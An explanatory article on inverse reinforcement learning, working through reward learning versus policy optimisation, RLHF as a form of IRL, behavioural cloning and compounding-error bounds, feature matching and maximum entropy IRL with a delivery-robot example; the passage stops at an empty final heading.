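# Inverse reinforcement learning: why learning a reward is separated from optimising it, and what the separation means for safety

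## What inverse reinforcement learning takes in and gives out

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent, such as a person, an animal or another machine, is trying to achieve from its recorded behaviour. The output is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour. The method assumes that the agent acts to make the total of these numbers large. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, introduced the problem in an abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Economists had by then spent a decade on a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields have arrived at much the same mathematics.

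Engineers who use IRL to build a machine usually then run ordinary reinforcement learning to find the behaviour that scores highest on the learned reward function. Learning the reward and optimising it are then separate steps, and any mistake in the learned reward becomes part of what the second step optimises. Much of the debate about IRL and safety concerns this separation.

### From a reward to a policy

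Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action, and the discount factor shrinks rewards that arrive later.

A delivery robot starts at a depot and has to reach a customer's door. The short route crosses a school yard and takes two steps, one into the yard and one to the door. The long route follows the road and takes three. The robot's owner wants the delivery made but dislikes having the robot among the children, so the step that reaches the door earns a reward of 10, the step into the yard earns −3, and every other step earns 0. Transitions are certain in this example. If someone sometimes locked the school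 gate, the action "enter the yard" would lead to the yard with some probability and otherwise leave the robot at the depot.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The return of a run is its discounted total of reward:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that practitioners commonly choose a value close to 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the short route returns −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6 and the long route, by road, returns 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the road is better even though the parcel arrives later.

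The true reward function expresses what the owner wants, and regret is the true reward an agent loses by following some policy instead of the best one. Suppose a designer forgets about the yard, so the robot's reward function gives the short route a reward of 9. The robot then takes that route on every trip, and each trip has a regret of 8.1 − 6 = 2.1.

Many results about IRL use one more quantity, the occupancy measure. It records how often a policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted:

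$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

For the long route, the occupancy measure is 1 for setting out by road, 0.9 for the first stretch of road and 0.81 for the second. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives 8.1 again, and in general $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a) R(s,a)$. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is useful because it splits the evaluation of a policy into a part that does not depend on the reward and a part that is linear in it. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward function.

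The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return, given the environment and the reward. For small environments one can work backwards. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The last stretch of road is worth 10, the stretch before it 0.9 × 10 = 9, and setting out by road 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. When there are too many states to list, reinforcement learning algorithms estimate these values by trial and error, often in a simulator.

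### The inverse problem and its two aims

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the most basic version, the environment and the demonstrator's policy are both known, and the task is to find a reward function that makes the policy optimal. Rawat and Rust describe IRL as inverting the forward problem, which maps a reward, a transition function and a discount factor to a policy. More than one reward function can fit the same policy. For example, a reward function that gives every action the same reward makes all behaviour optimal (*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016), so every IRL algorithm needs a further principle for choosing among the candidates.

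From the beginning, people wanted IRL for two purposes. One was to explain behaviour. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell suggested that IRL could supply computational models of humans and animals, which are hard to specify by hand. Common examples are foraging bees and singing birds. In this use, the reward function is the finding. Structural economics has a similar aim. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues inferred the preferences of Danish car owners under the country's very high tax on new cars, then used those preferences to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

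The other purpose was to build an agent that behaves well, which is called apprenticeship learning. An expert demonstrates a task, IRL infers a reward from the demonstrations, and a machine learns to do the task by optimising that reward. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Using that function to recommend routes improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

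Success means something different for each of these purposes. Skalse and Abate observe that someone who only wants to imitate a demonstrator need not care whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help with the imitation. Accuracy does matter to someone who wants to know what a person values. If IRL inferred a penalty of 30 for crossing the school yard instead of 3, the delivery robot would still take the road, and its engineer would be satisfied. But the figure would badly mislead anyone who used it to decide how long a detour the owner would accept.

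### Three models of the demonstrator

Inferring rewards from a record of behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are linked. This assumption is called the behavioural model, and most IRL algorithms use one of three such models.

The oldest, which Ng and Russell used, takes the demonstrator to be optimal:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$$

Suppose the owner steers the robot by remote control for a few weeks, and IRL has to infer the penalty for crossing the yard, with the value of a delivery already fixed at 10. If the owner always takes the road, the model implies only that the penalty is at least 0.9, where the two routes tie. If the owner crosses the yard even once, the model implies that the penalty is exactly 0.9, because an optimal demonstrator would use both routes only if they tied. IRL would infer this even if the crossing was a lapse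 of attention and the true penalty was much higher.

Boltzmann rationality allows for lapses. The demonstrator takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliable the demonstrator is. The owner takes the road on about 89% of trips at $\beta = 1$, but on only 55% at $\beta = 0.1$, which is close to chance. Mistakes are now informative, because the owner makes serious ones less often than minor ones. Given $\beta = 1$ and the road taken on 89% of trips, the algorithm can calculate that the routes differ in value by 2.1, and therefore that the penalty for the yard is 3. Ramachandran and Amir built their 2007 Bayesian version of IRL on this model. It combines prior knowledge with the expert's actions and returns a probability distribution over reward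 functions, whereas other methods return a single reward function.

Under maximum causal entropy, the third model, the demonstrator pursues reward and randomness together:

$$J^{\text{MCE}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right]$$

$H$ is the Shannon entropy of the policy's choice in a state: zero if the policy always picks the same action, and largest if it picks all of them equally often. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. The policy that maximises the objective has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, with $1/\alpha$ in the place of $\beta$, but with a "soft" value in the place of $Q^*$:

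$$Q^{S}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^{S}(s',a')/\alpha\big)\right]$$

The two models differ in how the demonstrator expects to act later. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values each action as though all its later choices will be perfect, although some will not be. The soft value in maximum causal entropy accounts for that later randomness, so it favours states from which many continuations are acceptable. Suppose the first stretch of road has two equally good pavements. Under the Boltzmann model at $\beta = 1$, the owner still leaves the depot by road 89% of the time. Under maximum causal entropy at $\alpha = 1$, the spare pavement adds 0.9 × log 2, or about 0.62, to the value of the road, and the share rises to 94%. Skalse and Abate defend the maximum causal entropy model as a rough picture of people with limited attention. A traveller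 may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with several changes, because a missed connection would lose more time than the changes save.

Economists derive the same formula differently. In their models, Rawat and Rust explain, people choose optimally, but their choices look random because they depend partly on circumstances the observer cannot see. The same choice frequencies can therefore come from someone who likes variety or from someone with private reasons. The approach has predicted behaviour well. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied an early form of it to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back for testing. This result is good evidence that the approach can predict routes, but weaker evidence that it identifies what drivers want.

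### The two stages

Reward learning takes in demonstrations (sequences of states and actions), a behavioural model and a description of the environment, and gives out a learned reward. The description includes the possible states and actions and, in many methods, the transition function and discount factor. In practice, reward learning also needs a family of candidate reward functions to search, such as all weighted sums of a few chosen features or all the functions a given neural network can represent.

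Policy optimisation takes in the learned reward and the environment, or a simulator of it, and gives out a policy. It no longer uses the demonstrations or the behavioural model.

In the delivery example, reward learning might take in 100 trips, 89 of them by road, and use a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ to infer a yard cost of 3. Optimising that reward produces a robot that takes the road on all 100 trips. This improves on the owner's behaviour only if the model was right to treat the eleven yard crossings as lapses. If the owner crossed the yard on days when the school was shut, the robot has learned to make a pointless detour on those days.

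Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became a standard way of aligning large language models, is a two-stage method of the same kind, with comparisons in place of demonstrations. People see two responses, $y$ and $y'$, to the same prompt $x$ and mark the one they prefer. The usual behavioural model, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability of preferring $y$ to $1/(1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))})$, which is Boltzmann choice between two options with $\beta = 1$. Engineers train a reward model $r$, normally a neural network, to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. They then freeze it and train the language model as a policy against it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey that treats RLHF as a form of IRL, describes this procedure. The usual objective for the second stage, given in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong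 Generalization* (2025), is to maximise the expected value of $r(x,y)$ minus a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, because only differences affect the preferences.

### IRL as a plan for alignment

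In the early and mid-2010s, researchers expected IRL to be one of their techniques for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The most impressive systems then were reinforcement learners such as the Go program AlphaGo. They could pursue a reward very well but could not coherently predict human preferences, so the preferences had to come from somewhere else. The crudest plan was to collect an enormous record of human behaviour, perhaps the internet, run IRL on it to recover a reward function that represents human values, and train an AI to maximise that function. Some people assumed that the last step would need no training, because a future machine would accept any reward function and maximise it.

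The plan joins the two original purposes of IRL and needs both to succeed. It builds an agent that is only as good as the account of human values it optimises. Researchers at the time knew that the plan was naive, because people are not fully rational and the reward functions an algorithm searches almost certainly leave out what people really value. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed assistance games, in which the human takes an active part and the machine learns a policy for helping, with no separate step of optimising a finished reward. But by 2022 the default in practice was to train a reward model on human preferences and then train a neural network against that model, with no human acting alongside the machine and no explicit allowance for people's uncertainty about their own preferences.

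## Reasons for learning a reward before acting on it

Behavioural cloning turns demonstrations into a policy without a reward function. It uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and it requires no simulator or reinforcement learning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) calls it the dominant way of learning from a fixed set of demonstrations. Learning a reward first takes more work and adds a second step where errors can occur, so it has to offer something that cloning does not.

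### A shorter description of the task

One reason, given by Ng and Russell in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes them as calling the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose the delivery robot serves a town with 1,000 junctions and may have to go to any of them. A table of the robot's policy needs an action for every pair of current junction and destination, a million entries in all. The owner's reward function needs two numbers, 10 for a delivery and −3 for a step into a school yard.

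The two numbers determine a route only in combination with a map, a discount factor and a planning algorithm, so part of the description has just moved into those. Reward functions can also be long. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities is a reward function, and that it reproduces the behaviour perfectly under the maximum causal entropy model. For an owner who takes the road on 89% of trips, this reward is −0.12 for setting out by road, −2.2 for entering the yard and 0 for everything else, including the delivery. It has as many entries as the policy and is useful only for copying the behaviour. IRL returns a short reward only if the designer restricts the search to short ones, such as weighted sums of a few features, and the true reward may not be among them.

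### Re-optimising when the environment changes

If the council closes the road, a robot with the true reward can plan again. Crossing the yard returns 6 and staying at the depot returns 0, so the robot crosses the yard. A cloned policy still chooses the road, because that is what the owner usually did at the depot.

Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues, who trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk by two methods. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a classifier can no longer tell its behaviour from the expert's. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) also uses a classifier, but one designed so that a reward function can be extracted from it. The researchers then disabled two of the ant's legs. The GAIL policy failed completely, whereas an agent using the AIRL reward developed a new crawling gait. The accompanying proof that AIRL recovers the true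 reward, up to a constant, covers only deterministic environments and rewards that do not depend on the action.

An error in the inferred reward can make the new plan worse. An inferred penalty of 30 for the yard does no harm while the road is open. Once the road closes, the inferred reward gives the yard route a value of −30 + 9 = −21, so the robot stays at the depot, with a regret of 6 per trip. More generally, reward functions that explain the same behaviour equally well can lead to different behaviour in a new environment.

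A copied policy can also handle some changes. Economists distinguish structural models, which infer preferences, from reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour without inferring preferences. Rawat and Rust note that reduced-form models can predict the effect of a new tax when past taxes have varied enough. Similarly, a policy copied from demonstrations with many different road closures could learn to respond to closures. Learning a reward helps most, compared with copying a policy, when a change has no close precedent in the data.

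### Doing better than the demonstrator

The owner's average return is 0.89 × 8.1 + 0.11 × 6 = 7.87. A perfect clone would copy the owner's lapses and get the same average. A robot that optimises the inferred reward takes the road every time and gets 8.1.

In practice, IRL has often failed to improve much on the demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call this a critical flaw of existing methods and trace it to the objective those methods use. Most look for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so a poor demonstration leads to a reward that favours poor behaviour. Maximum causal entropy IRL, for example, chooses a reward whose fitted policy collects the same features, on average, as the demonstrator. In the delivery example, the fitted policy crosses the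 yard on 11% of trips, as the owner does. The second stage improves on the owner only by removing that randomness, so it cannot correct anything the owner does consistently badly.

Brown and colleagues' method, T-REX, learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. For their tests on simulated robots, they saved an agent at many points early in its training, recorded a run from each and kept only the worst runs, in one case the worst nine. They drew 5,000 pairs of 50-step fragments and trained neural networks to give a higher total reward to the fragment from the better run. Finally, they trained a new policy on the learned reward, with a small added penalty for using too much force. Across robot and Atari tasks, the new policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

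The ranking makes this possible because it shows which differences between runs count as improvements, so the learned reward can extend the trend beyond the best run. It also rules out constant rewards, which fit any unranked set of demonstrations. In the robot tests, the experimenters ranked the runs by their true reward, which a real user could not do, but the method also tolerated considerable noise in the ranking. Without rankings, the learner needs some other information about what counts as an improvement. Brown and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner can be guaranteed to beat the demonstrator if it knows in advance which features are good or bad.

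*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) shows that a policy trained on a learned reward will beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator is bad enough and the learned reward is accurate enough. A simple version follows from the definition of return. If the learned reward is wrong by at most $e$ at each step, it misjudges the return of any policy by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. A new policy is therefore certain to beat the demonstrator if its lead on the learned reward exceeds $2e/(1-\gamma)$, or $20e$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. With a lead of 2, this requires errors below 0.1 per step. The robot's owner is already competent, so the robot's lead is only 0.23, and errors must be below about 0.01 per step to guarantee an improvement.

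### Compounding error

A policy trained by behavioural cloning learns from the states the demonstrator visited, but when it runs, its own actions determine which states it reaches. If the policy is driving a car, one wrong turn can take it to a street that appears in no demonstration, where it is more likely to make another mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task.

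Let the task last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at step $t$, in the states the expert visits at that step, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in familiar states. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on, in the worst case, each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps costs 1. Adding up the possibilities gives

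$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10, out of a possible 100. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the first sum is about 5, and it also grows with the square of $T$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the extra cost does grow this fast in some problems.

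The loss is smaller when mistakes can be repaired. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the learner hands control to the expert at the last step, then one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Each change alters the expected cost by at most $u$ times the probability of a disagreement at that step, so the extra cost over the whole task is at most $u\varepsilon T$. If a wrong turn adds only one step, then $u = 1$ and the bound is 0.1 instead of 10. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ when the expert cannot recover from the wrong turn, for example because it ends in a canal, and the bound is then no better than before.

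In this second bound, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits, which cloning does not control. Ross and colleagues control it with an algorithm called DAgger. DAgger runs the current policy, collects the expert's choice of action for each state the policy reached, adds these choices to the data and trains again. This requires an expert who is available throughout training.

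IRL can get a similar benefit without that expert, because the learner practises in the environment and the learned reward scores whatever it does there. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, compared the worst cases:

| What the learner tries to match | Practice in the environment | Expert on call | Worst-case loss, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's actions in recorded states | No | No | $\varepsilon T^2$ |
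| The expert's actions in the learner's own states | Yes | Yes | $u\varepsilon T$ |
| The expert's total reward, under every candidate reward function | Yes | No | $\varepsilon T$ |

The $\varepsilon$ in the last row is harder to make small. It is the largest gap in reward per step between the learner's runs and the expert's, under any candidate reward function. If a policy has a small chance of falling off a cliff at the first step, this measure counts every later step spent at the bottom. Swamy and colleagues therefore describe matching rewards as a harder problem with a stronger guarantee.

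Protection against compounding error comes from practice in the environment, since DAgger provides it without learning a reward. A learned reward adds a way to judge unfamiliar states when there is no expert to ask.

### When the quadratic gap appears

Foster and colleagues asked whether the quadratic growth is a property of cloning in general or of one way of doing it. The older analysis assumed a clone that merely counts wrong actions. Engineers usually minimise the logarithmic loss instead, which adds up $\log(1/\pi(a \mid s))$ over the recorded actions and so penalises a policy heavily for giving a low probability to something the expert did. For a deterministic expert $\pi^*$ and $n$ demonstrations, the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

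$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of candidate policies, which must include the expert's, and $R$ is the maximum total reward in a run. If the maximum reward per step is 1, then $R = T$, and the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $T$. In the older analysis, it grew with $T^2$.

The proof considers the probability $\rho$ that the clone and the expert disagree at least once during a whole run. The clone loses nothing on a run without a disagreement and at most $R$ on any other, so its expected loss is at most $R\rho$. Because the two behave identically up to their first disagreement, $\rho$ is the same whether one follows the expert and checks the clone or the other way round. Moving from the expert's states to the clone's therefore doesn't increase the bound. Ross and Bagnell's inequality still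 holds, but the older argument guaranteed only that the error rate per step falls in proportion to $1/n$, whereas with the logarithmic loss the probability of any error in the entire run falls that fast.

Quadratic growth returns when these conditions fail. If the policy has separate parameters for every time step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$. If the expert acts randomly, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$, and in general even being able to query the expert during training does not help. If no candidate policy matches the expert exactly, the mismatch can also reduce total reward by up to $T^2$ times its size per step, depending on how one measures it. Human demonstrators will often not meet these conditions. For example, an owner who crosses the yard on 11% of trips appears to act randomly to anyone who cannot see the school's timetable.

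Foster and colleagues also cloned neural-network experts on tasks of varying length, with rewards scaled so that longer runs could not have a higher total. Longer tasks did not significantly increase the loss in a simulated walking task or the Atari game Beamrider. The loss rose in a task of closing open brackets in the right order, because longer strings required a more complex policy. Every clone had the same architecture as its expert, so the set of candidate policies included the expert's. The theory mainly compares cloning with methods that query an expert. Foster and colleagues note that other work finds a better dependence on task length for IRL if the environment is known or available for practice.

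Compounding error can be worse for robots with continuous actions, such as joint angles. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), a clone that predicts well in the expert's states can still accumulate error exponentially, as $2^T$. The same paper proves that predicting actions from past states reduces this growth, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds that error grows linearly rather than exponentially if the system is stable and the policy suitably smooth. Neither remedy involves a reward. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested how many actions a cloned policy should carry out before it observes the scene again. Compounding error significantly affected the best number only with the smallest dataset, 100 demonstrations. Compounding error is therefore a good reason to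 prefer IRL when demonstrations are scarce and the robot can practise easily, and a weaker reason otherwise.

### A reward that people can inspect and edit

People can also examine a separate reward function before any machine acts on it, whereas a cloned policy contains no explicit reward to examine. If IRL infers a penalty of 30 for the yard, the owner can notice the figure, change it to 3 and give the corrected reward to a second robot with a different motor.

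Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, base their proposal on this advantage. They argue that most current methods do not separate reward and policy enough. Traditional IRL repeatedly solves for a policy while it is still learning the reward, so if the policy never explores some region, the reward function never acquires sensible values there. They criticise RLHF on similar grounds. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons with no separate reward model, combines reward and policy most closely, because it disperses the preferences through the model's weights. They call the result "Alignment Waste", meaning safety work that developers cannot move to a new model or correct without retraining.

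An alternative is to learn a score directly from expert data, without a policy. Training raises the score of states in the data and lowers the score of any negative examples. A separate, adjustable function then converts scores into rewards, so an engineer can change how strongly the reward responds without retraining the scorer. In a proposed "Alignment Flywheel", automated attackers search for states with the wrong reward, human experts judge the most important cases, and each correction has to pass further attacks and regression tests. When a deployed system fails, developers could then check whether the fault lay in the reward or in the optimisation. The same scorer could also run alongside a finished language model and discard bad lines of reasoning, without training the model further.

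There is little evidence for these claims. The paper appeared in a conference track for "Blue Sky Ideas", and its only demonstration is a toy 3D world in which an audit finds and repairs one region with a spurious reward. Its criticism of RLHF is also too broad, because the standard procedure freezes the reward model before training the policy. Complete separation is not new either, since T-REX learns its reward from ranked runs without access to the environment. T-REX also has experimental results.

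The proposal also has a drawback. Its score measures how closely a state resembles the expert data, so a good route that the owner never used may score badly, and the robot loses much of its chance to outperform the owner. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that editing is difficult too. Simple models that compare each state with stored examples are easy to correct locally but often generalise poorly in complex settings. Deep networks generalise better, but an edit can damage what they have already learned. Large reward functions are also hard to inspect. Nobody can read one with 360 million parameters, like the one for Google Maps, the way they would read a penalty of 30, so people have to test it case by case.

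### How accurate the reward has to be

For some of these purposes, the learned reward does not have to be right. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as deliveries made and yards crossed. Two policies with the same discounted feature totals then earn the same return, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose totals match the expert's, and that policy performs nearly as well as the expert even if the algorithm never finds the true weights. A reward that produces such a policy is enough for protection against compounding error, and for succinctness when the aim is to copy the demonstrator.

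For transfer or for outperforming the demonstrator, the learned reward has to rank correctly the options the machine will choose between, including ones the demonstrator never faced or never tried. Good imitation is no evidence that it does. Reusing a reward in another machine requires the same correct ranking. Inspection is a partial exception, because an owner can benefit from examining a faulty reward, for example by seeing a penalty of 30 and recognising that it is wrong.

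## How reward learning and optimisation alternate inside the algorithms

Most algorithms for learning a reward also optimise policies while learning it. To judge a candidate reward function, the algorithm solves the forward problem for that candidate to find the behaviour it would produce. It then compares the resulting policy with the demonstrations, adjusts the reward and repeats the process. One run of IRL can therefore include dozens of rounds of policy optimisation before it produces a finished reward for the second stage.

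### Matching features

The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is a simple version of this loop. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $R(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, and it describes each policy by its discounted feature totals:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The return of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. For the delivery robot, the features are a completed delivery and a step into the school yard. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the feature totals are (0.81, 0) for the road, (0.9, 1) for the yard route and (0, 0) for staying at the depot. The owner takes the road on 89% of trips, which gives totals of (0.82, 0.11).

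The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Choose the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. The weight vector can have a length of at most 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a wider margin.
3. If the widest margin is below a tolerance $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for these weights, compute its feature totals, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

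Suppose the robot starts with a policy of always crossing the yard. The owner's totals are lower than the robot's by 0.08 for deliveries and 0.89 for the yard, so the first weights penalise deliveries slightly and the yard heavily. The owner's delivery total is lower because the owner's parcels arrive a little later on average. The best policy for these weights is to stay at the depot.

In the next round, the weights must favour the owner over both a robot that always crosses the yard and a robot that never leaves. The widest margin comes from a positive weight on deliveries and a negative weight on the yard, in the ratio 10 to −9. Under these weights, the best policy is to take the road. The owner's totals are a mixture of the totals for the road and the yard, so no weights can make the owner better than all three policies, and the algorithm stops.

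Its output is the set of three policies. Abbeel and Ng suggest two ways of using such a set. A designer can inspect the policies and pick a good one, since at least one is guaranteed to do as well as the demonstrator, to within $\epsilon$. Or the machine can choose one at random at the start of each run. A robot that picks the road policy with probability 0.89 and the yard policy with probability 0.11 matches the owner's feature totals exactly.

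The last set of weights is wrong. If a delivery is worth 10, it puts the penalty for the yard at 9, although the owner's true penalty is 3. The error does not affect the guarantee, which follows from a short inequality. For true weights $w^*$ of length at most 1, and a policy whose totals lie within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's totals $\mu_E$,

$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w^*\| \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\le\; \epsilon$$

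This holds for every possible $w^*$, but it depends on having the right features. If the owner also dislikes noise outside the hospital and no feature records noise, a robot can match the owner's totals and still be much noisier. When the features miss only a small part of the reward at each step, the loss is correspondingly small.

Abbeel and Ng also prove that the loop ends after at most about $k/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$ rounds, times a logarithmic factor. In a driving simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that consisted of hitting as many cars as possible, and after 30 rounds the algorithm reproduced the general character of all five. The weight on collisions was 0.23 for the style that sought them out and −0.08 for the careful style. These weights look sensible, but the theory gives no guarantees about them, and the experiment had no true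 reward to compare them with.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Different policies can have the same feature totals. If a town has two roads with identical features, for example, the totals do not determine how to divide the trips between them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by choosing the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the demonstrator's features and is otherwise as spread out as possible. Trips then divide equally between the two roads. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a path $\zeta$ with feature counts $f_\zeta$ is

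$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the numerator over all paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. Rawat and Rust explain that this older model coincides with maximum causal entropy when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, it also counts the environment's randomness as entropy, which biases it towards risky behaviour.

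The algorithm looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. If the demonstrated paths have average feature counts $\tilde f$, their average log-likelihood is

$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$$

Differentiating $\log Z$ gives the feature counts that the model expects, so the gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

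The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrator's feature counts minus the learner's. If the learner enters the yard more often than the demonstrator does, the weight on the yard goes down. At the maximum the two sets of counts are equal, so the fitted policy has the same performance guarantee as in feature matching. In deterministic environments, every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum.

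Suppose there are only two routes, A and B, and the demonstrator takes A 80% of the time. Let the single feature be 1 for A and 0 for B, so that $\theta$ is the difference in reward between the routes. The learner takes A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where it takes A half the time, and the first gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If each update adds the gradient to $\theta$, learning proceeds like this:

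| Updates so far | Reward difference $\theta$ | Learner takes A | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 57% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 63% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 72% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 77% | 0.03 |
| Limit | 1.39 | 80% | 0 |

Learning stops when the learner is four times as likely to take A as B, which happens at $\theta = \ln 4$, or about 1.39.

Each row of the table requires solving the forward problem. With two routes the solution is a single formula, but in a city the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the paths by sweeping through the map twice. The backward sweep starts at the destination and computes, for each road segment, the sum of $\exp(\text{reward})$ over all paths from there to the destination. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each turn. The forward sweep starts at the origin and uses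 these probabilities to compute the expected visits to each segment, which give the learner's feature counts.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" used its method to learn the route preferences of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a map with more than 300,000 road segments. The reward had 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. The figure of nearly 80% that Rawat and Rust cite is the average share of a route's distance that the prediction matched, not the share of routes predicted correctly. The predicted route covered at least 90% of the real one on 53% of trips. Predicting the fastest route would have scored 72% and 43% on the same measures, so the learned reward gave a moderate improvement.

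### The same loop in economics

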